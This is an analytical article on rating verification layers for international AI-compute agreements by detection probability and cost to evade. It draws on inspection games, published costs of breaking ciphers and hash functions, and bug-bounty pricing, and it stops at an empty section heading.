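# Cost to evade and detection probability as measures of AI verification layers

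## What cost to evade and detection probability each measure

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check that everyone complies with it. Researchers who study possible agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) use the term "verification layer" for a set of mechanisms, such as security features in chips or programmes for whistleblowers, that could check compliance largely independently of other layers. A layer can be rated in at least two ways. Its detection probability is the chance that the verifier (the state or body checking compliance) discovers a given violation within a stated time. Its cost to evade is the least that the inspected state must spend to keep that chance below a stated level. The idea of rating a protection by what it costs to defeat comes from security economics, which studies what attacks cost and what people pay for them.

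*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to limit large training runs, the long computations that turn data into an AI model. Each state must declare in advance any run above a set quantity of computation on covered chips, and an undeclared run above that line is a breach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the same two states, that would cap the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips to check compliance with the cap. Under either arrangement, an official advising her government on how far to trust the checks can ask how likely a secret run is to be detected and what the other side would have to spend to keep it secret, though the two answers depend on each other more closely than the questions suggest.

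In early 1963, Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than figures derived by technical experts, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The quarrel was also about a real technique for weakening a test's seismic signal, and much of that argument concerned the cost to evade. Opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the technique was to carry out and what would follow if it failed.

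### Six layers, mostly untested

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers. One is security features inside AI chips, which could log traces of what a chip does. Two more use separate devices attached to the chips. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors record quantities such as power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

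Baker and colleagues warn that many of the listed technologies do not exist yet or have never been stress-tested, and that an inspected state could probably get around the chip features and the attached devices until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are closer to use, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. How well whistleblowing works, for instance, depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

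Other surveys also find that the technology is not ready, but they differ on how long it will take. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 article on a scheme in which two countries would move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres, estimates that the scheme's monitoring technology will be ready in one to two years.

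A detection probability for a single layer is hard to defend. A figure such as 80 per cent must be based on a record of past violations, trials in which a hired team tries to cheat, or a proof. There is no record of violated AI treaties, and nobody can run trials on a device that has not been built, so researchers rely on judgement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts 28 candidate mechanisms by informally weighing their costs and benefits, but the costs it gives as examples (loss of privacy, research still to do, difficulty of implementation) fall on the people who build and accept the checks, not on those who try to evade them.

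Another approach is to score the design of an agreement. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rates the intensity of verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, using six features such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections start automatically. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear arms, gets 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention gets 18.82. The scores, which use weights the team chose itself, are useful for comparing treaties on paper, but they do not translate into a detection probability or a cost to evade.

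Cryptographers can sometimes supply a proof. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider parties who are willing to cheat but do not want anyone to catch them at it, and name them covert adversaries. In their protocols the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability ε, the deterrence factor. One protocol, for two parties who compute something jointly from private inputs, gives

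ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

Here ℓ is the number of scrambled copies of the computation that one party sends, all but one of which the other party opens to check, and m governs how the protocol protects each bit of input. When ℓ and m are both 3, ε is 1/2; when both are 10, it is about 9/10. The designer sets this probability by choosing ℓ and m, and it is proven to hold against any opponent who cannot break the underlying encryption. There is no such proof for a power meter or an interview programme, where the chance of exposing a violation depends on how much effort the other side puts into passing.

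### One curve, read in two directions

One way to deal with that dependence is to include the effort in the measure. For a given violation (say, a run of a given size), a given set of checks, and a given time within which discovery would still be useful, let D(b) be the lowest detection probability the inspected state can reach by spending b, and let C(q) be the least it must spend to bring its detection probability down to q. These symbols are shorthand for this comparison, not established notation.

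More exactly, every plan s open to the inspected state has a cost c(s) and a chance of discovery p(s), and

D(b) = the smallest p(s) among plans with c(s) ≤ b,

C(q) = the smallest c(s) among plans with p(s) ≤ q.

An evader with a larger budget b can still use any plan that a smaller budget allows, so D(b) can only fall or stay the same as b grows. Likewise, requiring a lower detection probability never makes evasion cheaper.

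This table shows invented values of D(b) for two imaginary layers, assuming the state has no options between the rows.

| Spending by the inspected state (b) | D(b) for layer A | D(b) for layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 70% |
| $10 million | 80% | 65% |
| $100 million | 30% | 60% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 55% |

Reading from left to right gives D: with $100 million, the state gets its detection probability under layer A down to 30 per cent. Reading from right to left gives C: to get down to 30 per cent under layer A, the state needs $100 million. Each function is the inverse of the other, give or take the steps in the table. (C(50%) for layer A is also $100 million, because no cheaper plan gets as low as 50 per cent.)

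A detection probability is incomplete without the evader's budget, and a cost is incomplete without a detection level. Suppose an adviser reports only probabilities, 80 per cent for layer A and 65 per cent for layer B. Layer A looks better, and it is against a state that spends $10 million, but layer B is better against one that spends $100 million. If the adviser reports only a cost, $100 million could be correct for both layers, as C(30%) for layer A and C(60%) for layer B. Yet a government willing to risk a 30 per cent chance of detection might well refuse a 60 per cent chance. For layer B, the table shows only that $1 billion is not enough to lower detection to 30 per cent.

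Computer scientists already draw curves of this kind. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) study diagrams that break an attack into the steps it needs. They treat the greatest damage an attacker can do within a given budget as a security metric, and they also compute the whole frontier of cost against damage. They show that finding the maximum damage is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly, even for an analyst who knows every step and its price.

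D(b) and C(q) are both minimums over every plan open to the inspected state, but an analyst assessing a treaty can take the minimum only over the plans she has thought of. She may have missed one that is cheaper or harder to detect. Even if she estimates the cost and detection probability of every known plan correctly, her estimates of C(q) and D(b) can therefore be too high but not too low, and an estimate that is too high makes the checks look more effective than they are.

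The cost to evade also depends on how much the verifier spends. In a bank account example from *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), the cheapest attack costs 90 units if the defender spends nothing and 150 if the defender spends 30. An earlier method gave a single figure, 165, which in effect assumes that the defender has unlimited money. In an AI agreement, each inspection budget would likewise have its own D(b), and a cost to evade calculated for a fully staffed inspectorate would not apply if legislatures funded a smaller one.

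### When a state would violate

Whether a state cheats also depends on what it stands to gain and to lose. Let V be the value to the inspected state of a violation that stays undetected, and L the loss that it suffers if the verifier catches it, both in the same money as b. The state violates if

(1 − D(b))V − D(b)L − b > 0 for some b.

The first term is the value of success, weighted by the probability of avoiding detection. The state subtracts from this the loss L, weighted by the probability of detection. L covers the other parties' responses, which Baker and colleagues say could include sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees and even attacks. The last term is the spending on evasion, which the state loses whether or not the evasion succeeds. The words "for some b" matter because the inspected state chooses its own budget. The agreement deters it only if the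 expression is zero or negative at every level of spending, including levels the verifier did not consider.

A little algebra turns the condition into

D(b) < (V − b)/(V + L).

Spending on evasion lowers the left side, as intended, but it also lowers the right side because it reduces the net value of the prize. A high cost to evade can therefore deter even when detection is unlikely, but only if b is large compared with V.

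Without b, the rule is familiar from inspection games, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes as contests between an inspector with limited resources and a party with an incentive to break its obligations. In the basic game of *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an inspection succeeds with probability λ, a violator who escapes gains a profit l, and one who is caught pays a fine f. Someone who knows that the inspector will come obeys the law if λf exceeds (1 − λ)l. Replacing l with V, f with L and λ with D gives the rule above with the inequality reversed, except that λ is fixed and the violator cannot lower it by spending more. The inspector in these games is also a player who decides when to inspect, whereas D(b) takes the inspection plan as given.

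The rule also assumes that a state forfeits V when it is caught, which is reasonable if discovery comes early. Daley points out that a regime which detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. The state then keeps its gain, and its condition for cheating becomes V − D(b)L − b > 0, which is easier to meet. Aumann and Lindell's definitions differ on the same point. In the strictest one, a detected cheat learns nothing, and they compare the weaker arrangement to letting a bank robber keep the money. A detection probability for an AI agreement therefore needs a deadline, which for a training run should fall before the run ends.

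The inspected state acts on its own estimate of D(b), so it may stay honest under a weak regime if it overrates the checks, or cheat under a strong one if it underrates them.

### Breaking a device and evading a regime

Much of security economics measures the cost of breaking a system, which is narrower than the cost of evading a verification regime. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter defines cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in a system. Once an attacker has a working exploit (code or a procedure that uses a flaw to defeat a protection), the money is spent and the price is known. An inspected state, by contrast, has to keep evading the regime for as long as the hidden activity lasts. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and the state would have to keep evidence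 from reaching the verifier throughout that time, whether from a sensor or from a whistleblowing engineer.

The cost to break can be far below the cost to evade. Baker and colleagues want secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, to be at least tamper-evident. Unlike a tamper-proof feature, which resists interference, a tamper-evident one may be defeated but leaves a trace, so the verifier has to back it up with random inspections. A state might defeat such a feature in a laboratory for a modest sum and still have no affordable way to run thousands of altered chips without inspectors noticing.

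The cost of breaking a device can also be far above the cost of evading the regime, because a state can take a cheaper route around the device. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four tasks: establishing that declared computing work is what the state claims, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres or collections of chips exist. The inspected state needs to defeat the verifier at only one of these. They reason that it would choose the one where discovery is least likely, so the whole regime is about as good as its weakest part, though they briefly note that high costs at one point might change the choice. Including the state's budget, b, in the measure accounts for this exception, because at each budget the state picks the least risky violation it can afford. The weakest part of a regime at $10 million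 therefore need not be the weakest at $1 billion.

Longer violations should be easier to detect. Suppose that a violation consists of n separate acts, that the verifier samples each with probability s, and that sampling any one of them reveals the violation. The chance of discovery is then 1 − (1 − s)^n, so sampling one act in a hundred catches a violation of 300 acts about 95 per cent of the time. In a 2026 LessWrong post about monitoring AI computation, Naci similarly argues that a covert adversary is far less costly to defend against, since random sampling has to catch only one instance of cheating, though a commenter was sceptical. The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If a single exploit makes every sampled check come out clean, months of monitoring provide no more assurance than a day of it. The cost of the exploit is then most of what protects the agreement, and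 the cost to evade is again close to the cost to break.

### Three tests for a cost figure

People have estimated or observed the cost of defeating a protection in at least six settings that bear on AI verification. Two come from ordinary computer security: attacks on ciphers and hash functions, which keep data secret and reveal whether anyone has altered it, and bug bounties, which makers pay to anyone who reports a flaw. Exploit brokers, who buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, provide market prices. Analysts of nuclear safeguards have scored the cost of building a weapon alongside the probability of detection. The last two settings are attestation, in which an AI chip issues a signed statement about its identity, location or software, and the hiding of AI chips and data centres. The same three tests apply to each case.

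For some layers, a published attack or a paid reward gives a real sum of money for the cost to evade, though usually that sum is for breaking something, not for evading a regime over months. Other layers may have no such sum. If whistleblowing depends on the loyalty of accomplices, as Baker and colleagues suggest, an analyst would need to put a price on that loyalty.

Methods of attack improve, so an estimate of the cost to evade can become outdated. An agreement may have to rely for many years on an estimate made in the year it was signed. An exploit that was expensive to develop may also be cheap to reuse, so it matters how much of the cost is fixed, which the attacker pays once, and how much is paid for each chip.

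Whether a cost to evade deters a violation depends on the actor. A sum that would stop a criminal gang may be trivial for a government, and Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat AI verification will come from well-resourced states. In the decision rule, the cost b matters only relative to V, the value the actor places on the violation. A cost can be measured accurately and remain stable for a decade, yet still not deter a state that values the violation at a thousand times as much.

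## The price of breaking ciphers and hash functions

Cost works best as a measure in cryptography. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and a hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Cryptographers publish attacks on both, so anyone can examine the best attack known so far. An analyst can estimate the cost of breaking a cipher or hash function by counting the operations that attack needs and multiplying by the market price of computing each one. A sceptical government can repeat the calculation.

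### From operations to dollars

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. The most practical attack is to try them one after another. In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1993) designed a machine for this in enough detail to price its chips and boards, though he had no plans to build it. His figures convert operations to dollars in five steps.

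1. The right key turns up, on average, halfway through the search, after 2^55 or about 3.6 × 10^16 trials.
2. One chip, which costs $10.50 to make, tests 50 million keys a second.
3. A frame of 5,760 chips, with its boards and controllers, costs $100,000 and tests 5,760 × 50 million = 2.88 × 10^11 keys a second.
4. One frame therefore needs (3.6 × 10^16) ÷ (2.88 × 10^11) ≈ 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.
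5. Ten frames cost $1 million and need 3.5 hours.

The cost per key depends on how many keys the attacker wants. Wiener put the development cost at $500,000, so a single key would cost $1.5 million, including $1 million for the machine. If the machine ran without a break for a year, it would find about 2,500 keys at roughly $600 each, excluding electricity and repairs.

The number of trials is the same on any hardware, but the price of a trial varies widely. Wiener estimated that matching one of his frames would take 14 million workstations of the day. In 1997 William Crowell, deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a congressional committee that an internet group had needed 78,000 computers and 96 days to break one DES message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, objected that officials were quoting figures for general-purpose computers,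 which are badly suited to the job. *Overview*, the first chapter of EFF's book *Cracking DES*, says that some of the testimony may have been literally true but calls it deceptive.

EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 to prove the point. In July 1998 it tested 88 billion keys a second and won a public contest by finding the key in 56 hours. That was lucky, because 56 hours at that speed covers only about a quarter of the keys. *The Current State of DES* (*Dr. Dobb's Journal*, 1998) gives the price as $220,000 and the average search time as 4.5 days. The machine was slow for its price, since $250,000 worth of Wiener's frames would average 14 hours. But Wiener's design also needed half a million dollars of development, and EFF got a working machine for about a sixth of his total.

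At the launch, Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, said that nobody could use vast internet collaborations against real secret messages, because the volunteer projects that preceded EFF's could not hide what they were doing. A single machine can be hidden. Secrecy matters as much as price to an inspected state, since an attack that everyone notices does not help it evade inspection.

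### Renting the computation

The conversion is simpler for hash functions because attackers can rent the hardware. SHA-1, a standard from 1995, produces a 160-bit fingerprint of a file. An attacker who finds a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint, can in some settings get a signature on one file and transfer it to the other. The general method for finding a collision in any hash function of this length needs about 2^80 operations. In 2005 researchers published an attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2^69, which reduced the work by a factor of about 2,000.

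Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, estimated in 2020 that a collision would take one inexpensive graphics processor 27 years. The work divides easily among many processors, which rented for $35 a month each, so the cost is

27 years × 12 months × $35 = $11,340.

A chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker decides how each file begins, is more useful for forgery. It needs 107 processor-years, or about $45,000 on the same terms. Leurent and Peyrin paid $75,000 to carry one out. They rented 900 processors for two months, or 150 processor-years, at nearly $42 a month each. They attribute the overrun to higher rental prices and time lost in preparation. Neither sum includes their labour, although they describe the attack as extremely technical and say it took a lot of engineering.

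The table sets their estimate for an ordinary collision beside earlier figures.

| Year of the figure | Cost of an ordinary SHA-1 collision | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $700,000 in 2015, falling to $173,000 in 2018 | Forecast by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier |
| 2015 | $75,000 to $120,000 | Estimate for rented graphics processors |
| 2017 | $110,000 to $560,000 | Rental value of the more expensive phase of the first actual collision, at low and at list prices |
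| 2020 | $11,000 | Leurent and Peyrin's estimate |

Although the 2012 forecast assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, its figure for 2015 was at least five times too high. Better use of graphics processors accounts for much of the gap. The 2015 estimate almost immediately led the industry body that sets rules for web certificates to drop a proposal to keep issuing them with SHA-1.

The first SHA-1 collision, in 2017, took the equivalent of 2^63.1 operations, about four times the 2^61 estimated for the attack it built on, even though the team was lucky in the most computationally demanding phase. Part of the excess came from running the work across several data centres. Over the next three years, Leurent and Peyrin's better methods reduced the work for a collision by a factor of 11, from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 operations, measured on the same graphics card. For comparison, progress in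 chips between 1993 and 1998 made a million-dollar DES-breaking machine about six times faster.

### One computation, millions of targets

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. It relies on a large prime number, and many servers use the same few primes. "Imperfect Forward Secrecy: How Diffie-Hellman Fails in Practice", the 2015 paper that disclosed the Logjam flaw in how web servers negotiated this exchange, also estimated the cost of attacking the 1,024-bit primes then widely used. Most of the work depends only on the prime. An attacker who does this precomputation once can then break each connection that uses the prime with an estimated 30 days of work on one processor core.

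Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues estimated in 2015 that hardware able to finish one precomputation a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Their 2019 paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, lowered the estimate to about $13 million. The first stage accounts for $8 million of this (3 million special chips at $2 each, plus $2 million for design), and a second stage accounts for the other $5 million.

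Nearly all of the reduction is in the second stage, where the estimate fell from 35 million core-years to 1.1 million. A core-year is one processor core running for a year. In the meantime, another group had finished the same kind of computation for a 768-bit prime in about 5,000 core-years. The Logjam team had predicted around 37,000, but that prediction left out a more efficient method, and the team's software had also improved.

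Adrian and colleagues warn that estimates of this type can easily be wrong by a factor of 10. The $5 million also assumes that special chips would be 80 times cheaper than a supercomputer for this task. They take that ratio from a related problem and call it optimistic. Nobody is known to have built such a machine. Their conclusion that a state could afford the precomputation would still hold if the estimate were far off, since $13 million is about 0.12 per cent of the $10.5 billion that the United States budgeted for its main cryptologic programme in 2012. They also argue that leaked documents about the NSA's decryption of private networks are consistent with such a break, but accept that the agency may have used other means.

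The more servers share a prime, the more of them an attacker can expose for the price of one precomputation. According to the team's 2015 scans, a single precomputation would have exposed about 66 per cent of the servers that used one common protocol for private networks. If every server had used its own prime, the attacker would have had to repeat the precomputation for each one. Designers of an AI agreement face the same choice when they decide whether thousands of chips should depend on one secret.

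### What the figure leaves out

Each of these sums is the estimated cost of a published attack, so even a correct estimate is only an upper bound on the cost of breaking the protection. To rely on cost as a deterrent, a verifier needs a lower bound, which no list of known attacks can establish.

Someone may already have a secret attack that the published price leaves out. In 2012 investigators found Flame, espionage software that had spread in the Middle East and that researchers have linked to states. Flame posed as a genuine Windows update by using a forged signature, which its makers had produced with a then-secret attack on MD5, an older hash function. A published price for breaking MD5 could not have accounted for that attack.

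Designers can allow for a gradual decline. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of searching for it, while the legitimate user hardly notices the difference. EFF cites a group of cryptographers who recommended in 1996 that keys have at least 75 bits, or 90 bits if the data had to stay secret for twenty years. The additional 15 bits multiply the cost of a search by about 33,000, enough to absorb a halving of the attacker's costs every 16 months. An AI treaty with a long life could include a similar margin for its cryptographic parts. (The fall in the price of finding software flaws, which AI is now speeding up, is gradual in the same sense.)

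A margin of this kind gives no protection against a new method of attack. SIKE was a key-exchange method designed to withstand quantum computers, and in July 2022 the US standards institute, NIST, kept it as a candidate for standardization. Its smallest version was meant to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key. If one trial of such a key cost as much as one SHA-1 operation did for Leurent and Peyrin, the full search would cost around 10^24 dollars. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered this version's key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor, which would cost well under a dollar to rent for that time.

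Cryptographers had studied the problem behind SIKE for more than ten years, and nothing in the earlier estimates suggested that its security would fall so far. The practical harm was small because few systems depended on SIKE yet. If a treaty had already relied on it to authenticate reports from chips, the parties would at best have learned of the break from a public paper. If the inspected state had found the attack first and kept it secret, the verifier would have continued to trust the old estimate.

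A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, and estimates of the size required are still changing. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney revised this to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Analysts can count the operations such an attack needs but cannot price them in dollars, because nobody sells a machine of that size.

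### Which verification layers can be priced this way

The same method applies to the cryptographic parts of an AI verification regime. If a chip signs a statement about the software it runs, an analyst can count the operations needed to forge the signature without the key. If a device stores fingerprints of the data passing through it, she can estimate the cost of finding a collision in the hash function. Aumann and Lindell's proven detection probabilities hold only against opponents who cannot break the underlying encryption, and a government could use a count of operations to estimate what breaking it would cost.

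EFF points out that the price of a key search overstates what it costs to read encrypted files in practice, because there are other ways to get the text. It cites a 1997 study of criminal investigations in which the police had, in most cases, recovered the text by other means, such as asking the suspect for the key or finding another copy on the disk. An AI chip that signs its reports has a similar weakness, because the signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware that holds the key. With a modern signature scheme, forgery by computation is likely to be the most expensive option, so the cost to evade will depend on attacks on the hardware, which can't be measured in operations.

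The cost of defeating power sensors, sealed enclosures or whistleblower programmes can't be calculated by counting the steps of an attack, because researchers have not agreed on a best known attack, the work does not break down into identical steps, and nobody sells those steps at a posted price. A government that wants a cost figure for such a layer has to pay skilled people to attack the real system, then record what they spend.

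## Bug bounties and measured attack effort

When nobody can count the steps of an attack, its cost can still be estimated from what people are paid to carry it out. Makers of phones and browsers already pay for such work through bug bounties. The idea of using these rewards to measure the cost of breaking a system comes from Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002). Buyers at the time could not tell which of two products was more secure, and Schechter wanted a figure that a firm could measure and advertise.

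### Bounds from above and below

Suppose a firm offers $50,000 for the first working exploit against a rival's product, and someone delivers one. A criminal could have bought the same exploit for the same money, so the cost to break the rival's product is at most $50,000 and probably less. The firm can do this without the rival's consent. The result holds only until the rival fixes the flaw, so Schechter suggests that the firm keep the exploit secret, bind the seller to confidentiality, and have a trusted third party confirm that the exploit works and what it cost.

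Establishing a lower bound on the cost to break takes longer. The firm offers a standing reward for every new flaw in its own product, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so the absence of reports implies that the cost to break is at least the reward. Schechter's early example is RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its cryptosystem. He also considers a finder who sells a flaw elsewhere for less than the reward. The buyer could then report it to the firm and keep the difference, if the firm accepts anonymous reports.

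Starting with a high fixed reward is expensive because the firm pays the full amount even for flaws that are easy to find. Schechter proposes a reward that starts low and rises. Suppose one tester could find a flaw for $20,000 and the next best would need $50,000. The first would like to wait for a bigger reward, but once the reward passes $50,000, the second could claim it instead. The firm therefore pays no more than about $50,000, a quarter of what it would pay with a fixed reward of $200,000. The latest prices paid also give an estimate of the cost to break.

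Panton (2013) recommended in *Strengthening DoD Cyber Security with the Vulnerability Market* that the US Department of Defense hold auctions of this kind for software it is buying before the software is deployed, because repairs are cheaper then. A verifier choosing monitoring devices for an AI agreement would be in a similar position. If it bought an exploit against a device, it would learn that the device offered less protection than it had hoped, but it would have to trust the seller not to sell the exploit again to the inspected state.

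### One exploit, many thefts

Schechter suggests that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. A footnote adds the condition that the thief can't spread the cost of the attack over ten or more thefts, which at $100 each would cover it.

A year later Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who robs one victim after another. If there is no shortage of equally attractive victims, the value is

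E = (aG − cF)/d.

Here G is the loot from one theft, a is the chance that the theft succeeds, c is the chance that the thief is convicted, and F is the fine. The last term, d, is the chance that a theft exposes the exploit to the defenders, who then fix the flaw everywhere. The exploit survives each use with probability 1 − d, so the thief can expect 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d thefts in all.

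Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief has an 80 per cent chance of stealing $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of being convicted and fined $1 million. Each theft is then worth $80,000 − $10,000 = $70,000 on average. If 5 per cent of thefts expose the exploit, the thief can expect 20 thefts, and the exploit is worth $1.4 million. If 10 per cent do, it is worth $700,000. A system that costs $1 million to break is therefore worth attacking in the first case but not in the second, so the detection probability determines how high the cost to break has to be. A victim who compared that cost only with her own $100,000 would wrongly feel safe in the first case.

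A thief can also automate the exploit and attack many victims before anyone issues a fix. In Schechter and Smith's model, a thief who fails at any one target can lose the loot from all of them. Suppose every target holds the same loot and adds one percentage point to the chance of losing everything. Attacking n targets then yields, on average, n(1 − n/100) times the loot from one target, which is highest at n = 50. If each target adds only half a point, the best number is 100. Schechter and Smith expect each extra target to add extremely little risk where every organisation relies on the same packaged defence.

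They write that for an insider, one can compare the cost to break directly with the loot, because a typical insider commits a single crime against a single target. An inspected state resembles an insider because it has the monitored chips in its own buildings, but it might use one exploit on thousands of them. Its costs should therefore be compared with the value of the whole violation, V in the earlier decision rule, rather than the value of the computing that one chip can do. If the exploit would also work for a second violation, the value of that violation should be included too.

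### What an unclaimed reward proves

Suppose the parties to an AI agreement offer $1 million for a working exploit against a monitoring device, and after a year nobody has claimed it. By Schechter's argument, the device would cost at least $1 million to break. But the argument assumes that people who could find a flaw for less know this and go looking. In practice, people cannot tell in advance how long a flaw will take to find, and many will never start looking.

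The absence of reported flaws is stronger evidence that flaws are hard to find when people have put more work into looking. Suppose each person who looked put in $10,000 worth of work, all were equally skilled, and each dollar of work had the same small chance of success. If the expected cost of finding a flaw is μ, the chance of finding none after work worth T in total is e^(−T/μ). This is below 5 per cent unless μ is at least about T/3.

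If ten people looked, T is $100,000, and the parties can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the expected cost is above about $33,000. If a thousand looked, T is $10 million and the bound is about $3.3 million. The reward is $1 million in both cases and does not appear in the calculation, because it matters only through the work it attracts. (Searchers who want nothing but the money have little reason to spend $10 million between them on a $1 million prize, so the second case would be unusual.)

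A thousand searchers may amount to far fewer independent ones if they all run the same tools and miss the same flaw. The inspected state might also know things the searchers do not, for instance from design documents. A device installed in a few dozen data centres would attract less attention than a phone. Panton found that the phases in which people disclose a product's flaws lasted between three and ten years, depending on its market share, so a year without disclosures may be weak evidence that a device is secure.

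Searchers also have to believe they will be paid. If a searcher thinks there is an even chance that the maker will refuse to pay, a $1 million bounty has an expected value of $500,000. The blog post *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* accuses Apple of downgrading exploits to lower-paying categories and withholding payments until the press took up the case. Apple also pays only for the first complete report of a flaw, so a searcher can work for months and earn nothing because someone else reported it a day earlier.

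The bound fails if another buyer pays more than the reward. Schechter's point about resale covers buyers who offer less, but an exploit broker or the inspected state might offer $5 million. A finder who cares only about money would then sell to that buyer, and the verifier would receive no report, just as if the device had no flaw.

### What makers pay now

In late 2025, Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million, for an attack that takes over a device remotely without any action by its user (Apple, 2025). Bonuses, such as those for flaws in test versions of its software, can raise the reward above $5 million. The table compares Apple's current top rewards with the previous ones.

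| Type of attack | Until late 2025 | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, no action by the user | $1 million | $2 million |
| Remote, with some action by the user | $250,000 | $1 million |
| By radio, from close by | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Malicious app that escapes its confinement | $150,000 | $500,000 |

The list also covers Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which Apple processes AI requests from its customers' devices. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code there with whatever permissions he chooses. An attacker who already has a privileged position in the network can earn $100,000 for running unattested software on the servers. Google's highest reward, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, is $1.5 million for a remote takeover of a Pixel phone's Titan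 M2 security chip that persists and needs no action by the user. Google offers half as much if the takeover does not persist.

These sums show what makers are willing to pay, which may differ from what an attack costs. Apple raised its rewards for remote attacks and reduced them for routes it rarely sees in real attacks, so the gaps between categories partly reflect its priorities. Apple also says that the exploit chains in commercial spyware cost millions of dollars to develop. If so, few people could profit from developing one for a $2 million reward, and a lack of claims would not be surprising.

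Some of Apple's bug bounties have also gone unclaimed. Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded software on Mac computers, has been in the programme since 2020, and Apple has never received a report of a complete bypass that needed no action by the user. Apple now offers $1 million for broad unauthorised access to its iCloud storage service, which no one has demonstrated. Apple does not say how many people tried. But it has paid more than 800 researchers over $35 million since 2020, about $44,000 each on average, so many skilled people know the products and have reason to expect payment. The lack of a reported bypass is therefore better evidence that Gatekeeper is hard to evade than a year without reports would be for a new monitoring device.

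### AI-generated reports

A standing reward supports a lower bound only as long as somebody checks the reports, and language models have made reports very easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to confirm more than 15 per cent of reported flaws, but the share fell below 5 per cent from 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026). The number of reports also doubled in a year. The maintainers ended their bounty in January 2026.

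Several other programmes followed. In March HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty, and the volunteer project Node.js had to stop paying rewards because it depended on that fund. IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* reports that the database maker Turso closed its bounty in May, complaining that a report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to assess.

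On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, that its other programmes remain open, and that it paid researchers $17.1 million in 2025. Intel has suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. AI-generated reports are the suspected reason, but Intel has not confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026). A lack of reports after a programme closes is no evidence about the product, and a genuine report to an overloaded programme may wait a long time among the false ones.

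Some makers have changed their rules instead. Apple may stop processing reports for 180 days from people who repeatedly send ineligible ones, including unvalidated AI findings. It exempts reports that include a captured Target Flag, a marker built into its operating systems that proves how much control the attacker gained. Apple can verify a captured flag automatically, and the designers of a monitoring device could build in something similar. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google has raised its top Android reward and reduced Chrome payouts to shift money towards flaws that AI tools struggle to find.

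AI-assisted reports are also improving. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, has seen a rise in better ones, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. At curl, good reports had largely replaced bad ones by about March 2026, although the project no longer paid for reports. If AI tools let many more people search competently, a reward that still goes unclaimed will be stronger evidence than one that went unclaimed in 2020.

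### Effort measured in hours

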